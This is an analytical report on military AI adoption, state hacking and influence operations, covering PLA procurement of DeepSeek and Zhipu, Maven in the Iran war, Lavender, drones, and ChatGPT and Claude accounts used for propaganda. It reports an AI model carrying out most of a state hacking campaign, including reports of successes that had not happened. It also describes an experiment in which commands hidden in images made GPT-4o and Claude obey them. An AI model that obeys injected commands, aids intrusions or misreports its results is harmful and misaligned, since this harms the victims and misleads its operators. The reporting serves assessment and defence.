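In the most striking notice, that of 10 July, the buyer wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range, a practice environment where personnel can attack and defend computer systems without harming real ones. This is good evidence that some part of the Chinese military wanted to practise hacking with a commercial model. It is weaker evidence of an offensive purpose, because defenders also need a realistic attacker to train against.

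An award record would show that a contract existed, and proof that DeepSeek was running on the range would show deployment. Records of an exercise would show use in training. Showing that DeepSeek was used in an actual break-in would require separate evidence, such as traces of the model's work on a victim's network. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

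ChinaTechNews dropped that distinction on 21 November, the day IANS published its story. Its article, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), states that the military "is actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen for cyber training. According to a note at the bottom, AI had reworked an agency story and no human editor had reviewed it. The rewrite presented a purchase notice as actual use without any new evidence, and an assessor who found both articles might take them for two independent sources.

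The five purchasing records span 21 months and name models from several developers. Together they make it more certain that the PLA wants commercial AI on its own isolated networks, but they do not show that it has put the models to use. Because the models are open-weight, the PLA can run them without the developers' help. A tender naming DeepSeek therefore does not show that the company cooperated, and actual adoption could be well ahead of these records.

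The visits to Zhipu are harder to assess. The committees identified the visitors as people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, whose work they understood to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" in their inference that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In US intelligence estimates, that phrase usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for a higher rating. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed, which could have been a hacking project, a sale of office software or a security inspection.

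How much the visits should change an assessor's estimate depends on how likely they would be if Zhipu did no secret work for the bureau. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor starts with a 20% probability that it does such work, and thinks visits like these are three times as likely if it does. The visits would then raise the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of about 43%. But Remler writes that Zhipu depends heavily on sales to state-owned companies and is close to the government. If such a company would receive military visitors nearly as often anyway, the probability should hardly change.

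The public annex on Zhipu fills less than a page. The report also has a classified annex, and officials who can read it may have good reason to be more confident. Everyone else can judge the claim only by what the committees published. The visits and the October 2024 notice do not together show that Zhipu supplies the bureau, because the notice concerned an office network and the committees presented the two matters separately.

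### Absolute and relative capability

The chairmen's foreword also contains claims about what Chinese models can do. The six grades don't cover these claims, because a model's ability shows what a state could do with it, not whether the state has tried. People disagree about whether to measure that ability by itself or against a rival's. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described the speed at which China is catching up as the biggest disagreement in AI security.

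Remler, writing for CNAS, thinks it is a mistake to focus on how quickly China is catching up. If a Chinese system can run a hacking campaign by itself, he argues, it threatens the victims whether or not an American system is better. A dissident in China gains nothing from a stronger model in California. He also thinks rankings lead to bad policy, because governments become complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A specific threshold gives them a clearer goal, such as delaying when Chinese AI can sustain certain kinds of autonomous hacking.

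He illustrates this with two charts of scores from one hacking test, CyBench, only the first of which might reassure an American official. The first, headed "A Widening Cyber Gap", tracks each country's best score up to April 2026. The second, headed "Increasingly Dangerous Capabilities?", compares the scores with levels of danger, from basic exploits to complex autonomous operations.

The foreword supports his argument, perhaps unintentionally. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. By their own dates, the lag had barely changed, to about five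 months. The important change was that anyone could now download a model with this ability. The developer competes with Zhipu and so had an interest in raising the alarm, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, identified the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight release to date.

Absolute measurements have their own problems. Remler notes that models score higher on the same tasks when testers give them better supporting software, so scores partly reflect the test setup. He also concedes that existing tests do not yet fully support his approach, and he uses American models as reference points throughout.

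Relative capability still matters when two sides are trying to defeat each other. Suppose an attacker needs 24 hours to plan a strike and the defender needs 20 to move its forces. If AI cuts these times to 6 and 4 hours, the defender still escapes. If only the attacker has AI, the defender still needs 20 hours and is 14 hours too late. The attacker needs 6 hours in both AI cases, so the outcome depends on how fast the defender can move.

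A comparison of opposing forces' AI should cover the systems they have in service, which can differ greatly from the best models in each country's laboratories. An army with a slightly worse model could still gain an advantage by being the first to put it into every headquarters. In testimony to the House Select Committee, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI rather than to achieve artificial general intelligence. If he is right, rankings of the most advanced models are weak evidence of China's progress towards its own goals.

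The risk from hacking depends on both measures. Remler says that a fully automated Chinese attack capability would pose a greater risk however much American systems improved. This slightly overstates the case, because defenders with a stronger model can find and repair flaws before attackers discover them, although the repairs protect only organisations that install them. The foreword cites public reports that the attacker who breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These breaches happened even though stronger American models existed at the time.

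The lag also helps forecast how long defenders have to prepare for a new ability. If Chinese models trail American ones by three to nine months, an ability that first appears in an American model will be available in a Chinese one roughly that much later. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, which would keep the ability from some foreign criminals but not from the Chinese state.

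## Military use: what armed forces have adopted and what it changes

Armed forces mostly use two kinds of AI. Vision models find objects such as tanks in photographs and video, and language models read and write text and computer code. Military agencies have trained their own vision models for years, but the best language models come from companies, and a headquarters has to do a lot of work before it can use one.

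### From public release to military service

A PLA unit can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek on the day of its release, but a closed model requires a contract, and the two sides may not agree on its terms. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" and Anthropic refused, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude within six months.

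Engineers then install the model on a closed network with no connection to the internet. They need suitable chips on the premises, security approval, and software to link the model to the network's existing systems. Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, showed early on that the department's ordinary computers were unsuited to modern AI, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. Claude was the first leading language model on American classified networks, and it proved hard to replace. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said that he could not just "turn on a few other models that easily". In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move off Anthropic's models was nearly complete, about seven months after the president's order.

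WireScreen found that US export controls had caused failed tenders and chip shortages for Chinese units. Yet Nvidia's A100, which the US banned from sale to China in October 2022, still appears in 177 procurement records.

A general model contains little information about a particular army's equipment and abbreviations. Engineers can train it further on military documents, or connect it to a database that it searches before answering. Both methods require accessible data, but military reports are often stored in incompatible formats on separate networks. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* (2026) identifies access to data as critical to wider use of AI in military planning and operations, and in April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the Pentagon's restrictive data rules. The PLA also has few records of modern combat to train models on, because it has not fought a major war since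 1979.

A model for the front line has to be small enough to run on a vehicle or drone. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely or by distilling it into a smaller one, but this usually makes it less capable. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which need about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each and about 336 at half a byte. Even a powerful computer board for drones has around 64. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reports that Chinese military researchers consider R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. They prefer DeepSeek's V3, but warn that it reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Jamestown describes V3 as more compact, but DeepSeek published both models at the same size, so the researchers may have had a smaller derivative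 in mind.

Finally, the model has to work with the command system, the software through which officers see the battlefield and give orders. Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon, drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. Each source needs a connection that keeps working when a sensor or a format changes. Testing also takes time. Jamestown reports that Chinese evaluators found DeepSeek's response times erratic and its results hard to reproduce on a strained network, and that their samples were too small to give much confidence. Project Maven began in 2017, and the Pentagon decided only in March 2026 to make Maven Smart System a permanent programme with its own place in the budget.

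### How each use could shift the balance

Sorting intelligence is the most mature military use of AI. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. A vision model can pick out the few that show a ship or a missile launcher and leave an analyst to check them. This helps armies that collect more data than their staff can review, but it endangers forces that rely on hiding. Probasco and colleagues found many PLA requests for AI to detect submarines, including by their sound. If such tools worked well, American submarines would be less safe near Taiwan, and Washington would find it harder to deter an attack there. But forces trying to hide can respond with decoys and quieter engines, and software cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor.

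In planning and target selection, AI connects steps that staff used to do by hand. A Maven user can select an object that a vision model has marked, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack on the same screen. Language models let the user question the system in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The advantage is greatest for an army that must hit many moving targets quickly. Such tools might also help an army with weak officers, and Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA wants them partly for this reason. However, Lim (2026) points out in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the PLA's own newspaper has long promised that AI will not replace commanders.

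Most drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, which an enemy can jam. A drone with a small vision model on board can lock on to a target and steer itself over the last stretch after the link fails. Swarm software also lets one operator direct dozens of drones. The PLA has asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Self-steering drones make jammers and skilled pilots less valuable and large factories more valuable. China would probably gain the most from this, though a small country under attack can also gain from cheap weapons that still work under jamming.

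Logistics attracts less attention. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Small improvements here can matter a lot. An army that raised the share of its 1,000 tanks fit for action from 60% to 70% would gain 100 usable tanks without buying any. Such gains come gradually, though, and an enemy can make them too.

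In cyber operations, AI can search software for flaws, write code and sort stolen files, so a hacking unit can pursue more victims with the same staff. Defenders benefit too, but an attacker may need only one unpatched machine, so large organisations with old equipment are likely to suffer most.

### The United States: targeting in Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, a Washington Post report reprinted by The News, cites three people familiar with Maven who said that the system, with Claude embedded in it, had provided real-time targeting and ranked targets by priority. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials also said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top targets and help choose the weapons. This is good evidence that Maven was used. The evidence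 for Claude's use gets the same grade but is thinner, since it comes from unnamed people. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted in March that the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it was using the model.

CSIS writes that the 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours were ten times what had been possible before Maven, but it names no earlier campaign for comparison. The first day is also unrepresentative, because planners can prepare its targets in advance. US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, which averages about 300 a day for the other 40 days.

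The best comparison comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that served in the invasion of Iraq. Even if the reduction in staff was far less than a hundredfold, it would be large. But an exercise has no real enemy, and two decades of better sensors and communications must explain part of the difference. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that vision models had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold gain. If the gains multiply, targeting is now 50 times faster, but insiders supplied most of these figures and had reason to think well of the system.

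Adoption has been quick since 2025. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). These figures show deployment and use, but not whether decisions improved. Defense One (2026) argued during the war that the push for speed could leave planners unable to check their data.

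On the war's first day, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish that AI put the school on a target list. To settle that, investigators would need to know which database listed the building, what the software recommended and who checked it.

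Outsiders may find it harder to follow what the Pentagon does next. After the president had its AI office renamed the Super Intelligence Office, experts urged it to publish the kind of information it used to provide (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, November 2026).

### China: purchases and distillation

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) draws on 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The awards went to 1,560 organisations, and the study classified the 338 that won two or more. Of these, 243 (72%) were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. The study's best-known finding, that over 70% of suppliers were nontraditional vendors, therefore applies only to repeat winners.

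The money went mostly to older suppliers. Among these repeat winners' contracts with a published value, state-owned companies won $242.9 million, nontraditional vendors $100.8 million (26%) and research institutions $43.4 million. Some nontraditional vendors have informal ties to the state that the method could not detect. Military-civil fusion has brought new companies into the market, or at least coincided with their arrival, but the state arms makers still get the largest contracts.

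The Chinese military's AI contracts with a published value came to $535.5 million over two years, a small sum compared with the several hundred billion dollars it spends each year. The true total is higher because these records leave out classified purchases. The number of awards between May and December rose by 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

Requests for proposals, which are graded only as purchase notices, suggest a good deal of experimentation. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 from the same two years. Most of those for command, intelligence and targeting had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. None of the 9,000 was for a major weapons system.

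Requests for DeepSeek multiplied in 2025. Jamestown found dozens of documents naming it over six months on a procurement platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies had won most of the resulting contracts. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all of these tenders. McFaul and Bresnick describe one request from a PLA unit for DeepSeek to translate, analyse flight paths and compare images, and another for a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. They conclude that the PLA "is deploying" such models, but these examples are only purchase notices and do not establish that the systems are in use.

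McFaul and Bresnick also quote a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui for a DeepSeek cyber range. That notice shares two key phrases with the July 2026 notice that IANS described. The later notice may be a follow-up or concern the same project, so an assessor should check before counting them as two programmes.

Chinese military researchers have also distilled American models, Baptista found in a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. Cheung (2026) reviewed dozens of papers for Jamestown in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. In one paper, members of a PLA unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models for summarising computer code and found no significant loss of accuracy or completeness. In another, researchers at Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory had an OpenAI model answer each question eight times. They corrected the weaker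 answers by hand and used the results to improve their own model.

These papers are weaker evidence of military adoption than a purchase notice. Cheung argues that real abilities are probably ahead of what the papers show, because military journals take one to two years to publish and the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. He is probably right, but some of his examples are weak. He cites one paper as work on concealing distillation, but its title is about backdoor attacks in federated learning, in which several parties train a model together. Security researchers in many countries study such attacks.

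Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that academics commonly distil the major companies' models and that people largely accept this within limits. Cheung himself calls distillation important to Chinese AI but "not decisive". A copy of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, would now give the PLA little it could not get from a free Chinese model. Distilling the reasoning of the newest American models would matter more, but the published papers are too old to show whether the PLA has done so.

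### Israel, Ukraine and Russia

In April 2024 the news site +972 Magazine published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI during the war in Gaza. They described Lavender, a system that marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and Gospel, which proposed buildings to strike. The officers said Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time and that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. If that error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked up to 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

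The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The officers' anonymous, first-hand accounts are evidence of the system's use, but they do not show how many of those killed in Gaza would have survived if the army had chosen its targets without AI.

In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an attacker needs on average about 1.3 drones per hit instead of almost seven. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and success rates change whenever the enemy adapts. Ukraine also uses Delta, a command system that gives its units a shared picture of the battlefield.

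Russia has similar weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian strike drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, using an Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made board. A captured drone is good evidence of deployment, even when the evidence comes from an enemy, but examining its parts cannot establish how often it chose the right target. Both armies had self-steering drones by 2025, but neither had broken through the other's lines by the end of that year.

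### State hacking

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The company estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The attackers got into a few of the targets. Claude's output included some false successes, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check it. This is strong evidence that AI was used in the attacks, but it does not show how much the group would have achieved without it.

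In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported finding malicious software that used Alibaba's Qwen model to write its commands. The team attributed the software with moderate confidence to APT28, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. Qwen's weights are open, so the case is evidence about Russia's hackers, not about Alibaba or the Chinese government.

### Decisive advantage or slow gains

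McFaul and Bresnick write that many Chinese strategists expect the army that makes better use of AI to have the advantage in future wars. The PLA's main theory of war calls for paralysing an enemy by striking critical points such as headquarters, sensors and communications. If AI could find those points faster than the enemy could move or hide them, it might decide a war within days. CSIS already describes a "revolution in military intelligence and targeting".

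One argument for expecting slower gains is that AI speeds up only some parts of a strike. Suppose a hypothetical strike takes ten hours: four to sort the intelligence, one to get approval and five for the aircraft to arrive. If AI makes the sorting ten times faster, the total falls to 6.4 hours. Making the sorting another five times faster saves only about 19 more minutes. Better software also does not refill missile stocks, and an enemy can learn to deceive it.

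In some strikes, forces spend most of the time waiting for intelligence. If missiles are already in range and a commander has approved a type of target in advance, sorting intelligence may take nearly all the time, so doing it ten times faster makes the whole strike almost ten times faster. This gives commanders a reason to stop approving each target individually, which removes a chance to catch errors.

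The PLA seems to expect gradual progress. According to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes a military that is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" but betting on incremental gains. The many small contracts fit that description.

The best Chinese models trail the American leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, but the index does not test how models cope with jammed radios or enemy decoys. General test scores therefore do not settle which models would work better in military use.

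So far the evidence supports large gains in particular tasks, such as sorting images and guiding drones through jamming, but not a decisive advantage over an equal opponent. The Iran war is a poor guide because the United States was far stronger than Iran with or without Claude. However, the largest studies of PLA purchasing stop in 2024, before the current models existed, so the PLA could now be adopting AI much faster. A decisive advantage would be more plausible if large contracts for finished systems appeared, or if a navy showed that it could reliably track an equal opponent's submarines.

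### What remains if the AI works perfectly

Reliable AI would prevent some military harm. A reliable Lavender would not have marked the 3,700 people who, on the officers' figures, were not militants. Reliable models would also be harder to trick. Cheung describes a Chinese experiment in which researchers hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions of Claude obeyed them. A war that starts through this kind of error is a mixed risk, because it also depends on how much a government lets the machine decide.

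Other deaths in Gaza would have happened even if Lavender had identified every target correctly. The officers told +972 that the army had at times accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, so a bomb aimed at the right man would still have killed his family and neighbours. Stricter rules, enforced by someone outside the chain of command, would have prevented many of these deaths, so they are mainly a state harm by the government test. Although Israel has elections and independent courts, the test depends on whether anyone could stop these particular strikes.

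Better AI also helps an aggressor. A Russian V2U drone that never missed would make Russia's invasion more destructive, while an equally accurate Ukrainian drone would help resist it. Neither test establishes whether the death of an invading soldier counts as a harm, so an assessor has to state at the start whose losses are included. Accurate submarine tracking, the structural risk Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, would still be dangerous under both tests.

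Whether a reliable model prevents hacking or assists it depends on who runs the model, as with covert persuasion. A perfectly reliable Claude would have refused to take part in the hacking campaign that Anthropic discovered, but a reliable copy of Qwen on a Russian military server would help its operators hack.

A company's terms of use can also restrain a government, but only weakly. Anthropic's refusal kept the Pentagon from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons, but within months SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply models for classified networks, so the Pentagon could continue without Claude. The PLA can run an open-weight model without a supplier's agreement. A binding limit on either military would have to come from a law, a court or a legislature that could stop the use whichever model the military chose.

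## Influence operations: reach and persuasion

To change opinion, an influence operation has to get through five stages: planning, producing material, distributing it, getting enough people to notice it, and getting them to believe it. AI has made planning and production much cheaper but has helped less with the later stages, which determine whether the operation has any effect.

| Stage | What AI makes cheaper | What stays difficult |
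|---|---|---|
| Planning | Manuals, target lists, profiles of opponents, progress reports | Learning whether the last campaign worked |
| Production | Articles, comments, translations, images, fake audio | Finding a story that people want to repeat |
| Distribution | Invented profiles, and software to run many accounts | Escaping bans, and gaining followers or a respected outlet |
| Attention | Many versions of a message to test against each other | Competing with everything else people could read |
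| Changed belief | Long conversations tailored to one person | Getting people to have them, and outlasting the other side's replies |

Much of the evidence on planning comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes nine influence operations that used Claude. Three Iranian state propaganda bodies had Claude write campaign plans, doctrine manuals and lists of targets, work that would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. A Russian organiser in the Central African Republic used Claude to draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and then to score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

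AI clearly reduces the work of producing material for influence operations. One person in northern Bangladesh, rotating through 29 Claude accounts, produced at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 fake news sites that published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site, in *Generative Propaganda* (2025). After the site began using OpenAI's models in 2023, its daily output more than doubled, and 880 Americans who read samples found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

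Producing more content has seldom brought influence operations more readers. LKM's articles drew little engagement, even though the agency had set up more than 250 fake X accounts to comment on them. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told KQED in 2024 that AI did not help propagandists overcome their main challenge, distribution. In the Anthropic cases, the content that reached the most real people went out through state media that already had an audience, including FM radio, shortwave and global television.

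### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on a six-category scale from *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), which Nimmo proposed before he joined OpenAI. He argued that investigators cannot measure changes in opinion while an operation is running, and often do not know what it was meant to achieve. In 2016, for instance, Russia's Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 opponents came, and nobody was hurt. Nobody can say whether the operation worked without knowing what the Russians wanted.

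View counts don't measure an operation's effect either. Up to 126 million Americans could have seen the agency's Facebook posts, but this shows only that the operation was large. Nimmo's scale instead tracks how far the material spreads beyond the community where the operators first planted it.

| Category | How far the material has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese-origin posts about US data centres (2026) |
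| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | LKM's fake news sites (2026) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | A false Russian think tank (2026) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Iranian articles under invented names (2026) |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Russia's "Dark Clark" (2026) |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails (2016) |

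A rating applies to one moment, so it can rise and later fall. Hostile attention counts as much as approval. If a minister goes on television to deny a forged story, the rating can go up even if most viewers believe the minister. Nimmo put the Houston rallies in Category 6 despite their tiny turnout, because the organisers had encouraged people to bring guns.

The scale works poorly for operations that do not seek a large audience, a weakness that *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses. In one of Anthropic's cases, an account that it linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates was used to write testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council and compile files on 18 members of the European Parliament. Anthropic rated the operation 3, based on the operation's social media accounts. Persuading a dozen diplomats could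 matter more than reaching a million strangers, but it would not change the rating unless it had a visible result. Anthropic is also inconsistent about the testimony, since its overview describes it as delivered in a live session and its case study says Anthropic could not confirm that it reached its audience.

### OpenAI's 2026 cases

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes the lowest-rated of the company's main cases. One group of ChatGPT accounts, which probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, wrote comments in the voices of ordinary Americans complaining that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Another group produced cartoons attacking US tariffs and asked ChatGPT to leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. Related accounts on X falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data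 had leaked.

OpenAI placed this activity in Category 1, the lowest. That rating involved some judgement, because OpenAI also wrote that the operators had posted on several platforms, which would put an operation in Category 2. Most posts drew little or no response. The Chinese embassy in Washington told reporters that it was unfamiliar with the research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent*.

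Many of the data-centre posts linked to real news stories about power prices, so the deception was mainly about who was posting. OpenAI has an interest in the case because it depends on new data centres and was itself a target. The case is good evidence that people in China tried to join an American argument, but it does not show that opposition to data centres comes from China.

In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a more elaborate effort, in which operators in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a website that claimed to be an Israeli "expert community" and published a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. An article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food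 chemistry.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising the site and did not use it for the site's articles. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light. The institute's own accounts had few subscribers, but related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

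The two October operations, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* names "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines", went further. Dark Clark was a Russian effort in Latin America, run through a supposed research platform called the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and relations with India. Its local employees did honest research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians, who managed them through an invented woman called Mia Clark.

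The operation also spread forgeries. In a fake recording spread during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reported on another fake recording, in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. The operators also claimed to have sent an email in the name of Lima's education authority, telling schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

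Responses from officials and politicians fit the definition of Category 5, and Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had rated so high. But the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not accept their claims of success. The rating describes the whole operation, and ChatGPT played a limited part in it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators mainly used the model to write internal reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign content, though it did write some fake leaked documents and audio scripts for them.

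The Iranian operation used AI more directly on the text it published. The operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and had it draft emails offering the articles to editors. OpenAI found that about a dozen small and medium outlets had published almost 100 articles under the seven names between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and a parallel effort to post social media comments 2. The same people using the same model therefore did much better when they placed articles in publications that already had readers than when they tried to attract their own.

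### Has AI changed much so far?

In 2023 OpenAI and academic partners forecast that language models would make influence operations cheaper, easier to scale and available to new groups. The forecast was right about cost, but its critics argue that lower costs have not yet produced much influence. OpenAI's first report on such operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), found no significant increase in their audience due to the company's services. By October 2026 the company had exposed 30 operations, few of which had rated above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures impact from 1 to 6. The research firm Graphika similarly judged the operations to be of low quality. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy recall that researchers had expected sophisticated deception, but their subtitle calls what they found "AI slop".

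The October operations, however, rated 4 and 5. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher quoted in Bot Mutiny, thought AI had made the Iranian articles read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. Small teams writing in a foreign language could now do work that used to require skilled native writers.

The reply works better for Iran than for Russia. Dark Clark depended on paid local staff, forged emails and knowledge of old quarrels between Poles and Ukrainians, and OpenAI itself said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Such operations had reached these categories before. Nimmo rated an Iranian campaign 4 because Reuters briefly reported its false story about Qatar's World Cup, and Russia reached 6 in 2016. The October ratings therefore show that operations using AI can succeed, but not that AI made them succeed.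 To establish that AI was the cause, an investigator would need to compare similar operations with and without AI, or study one before and after it adopted a model, as Wack and colleagues did when they measured output.

Anthropic's ratings were also mostly low. It rated eight of its nine operations, placing one in Category 1, three in Category 2, three in Category 3 and one in Category 4. The Category 4 operation was in the Central African Republic, where its material went out daily on a radio station created by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic traced the operation to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which it said was now under Russia's foreign intelligence service. Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, although OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to Politology. If Politology ran both,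 the operation that each company rated highest was run by an organisation with long experience of influence work without AI.

### Influence for hire

Private firms or contractors appear in several of these cases, which makes it harder to tell whether the risk comes from a state. LKM's sites changed their politics to suit whoever was paying. They published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most favourable to its government, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed them. An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold a system for manipulating Malaysian elections that managed about a thousand fake accounts. Someone requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, but this does not establish that he or his office knew about it.

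Such firms can sell to a political party, a company or a foreign ministry. Effective legal limits on one government would remove a customer but leave the firms in business, so part of this risk is general misuse. Before attributing a firm's work to a state, an assessor needs evidence that the state paid for it or directed it. The Chinese company in OpenAI's June report comes closer to that standard, because its operators uploaded work reports and appeared to have provincial governments as clients.

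### Operations on models that no foreign company controls

OpenAI and Anthropic can ban an account, but the people behind it can continue their work elsewhere. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) links an operation that OpenAI stopped in 2024 to one that Anthropic later found on Claude. OpenAI (2025) also reported that a Russian operation it had banned returned and made videos with other companies' tools. A state that runs its own model, or a downloaded copy of an open-weight one, doesn't need an account that a company could ban. OpenAI has found that China's plans for what Chinese security officials call "cyber special operations" favour Chinese open-weight models that units run locally.

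In August 2025 two Vanderbilt University professors described nearly 400 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the company seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The documents described software that tracks public debate, profiles individuals and writes messages tailored to them, partly with DeepSeek's models. They also mentioned profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running networks of bots or profiling people psychologically.

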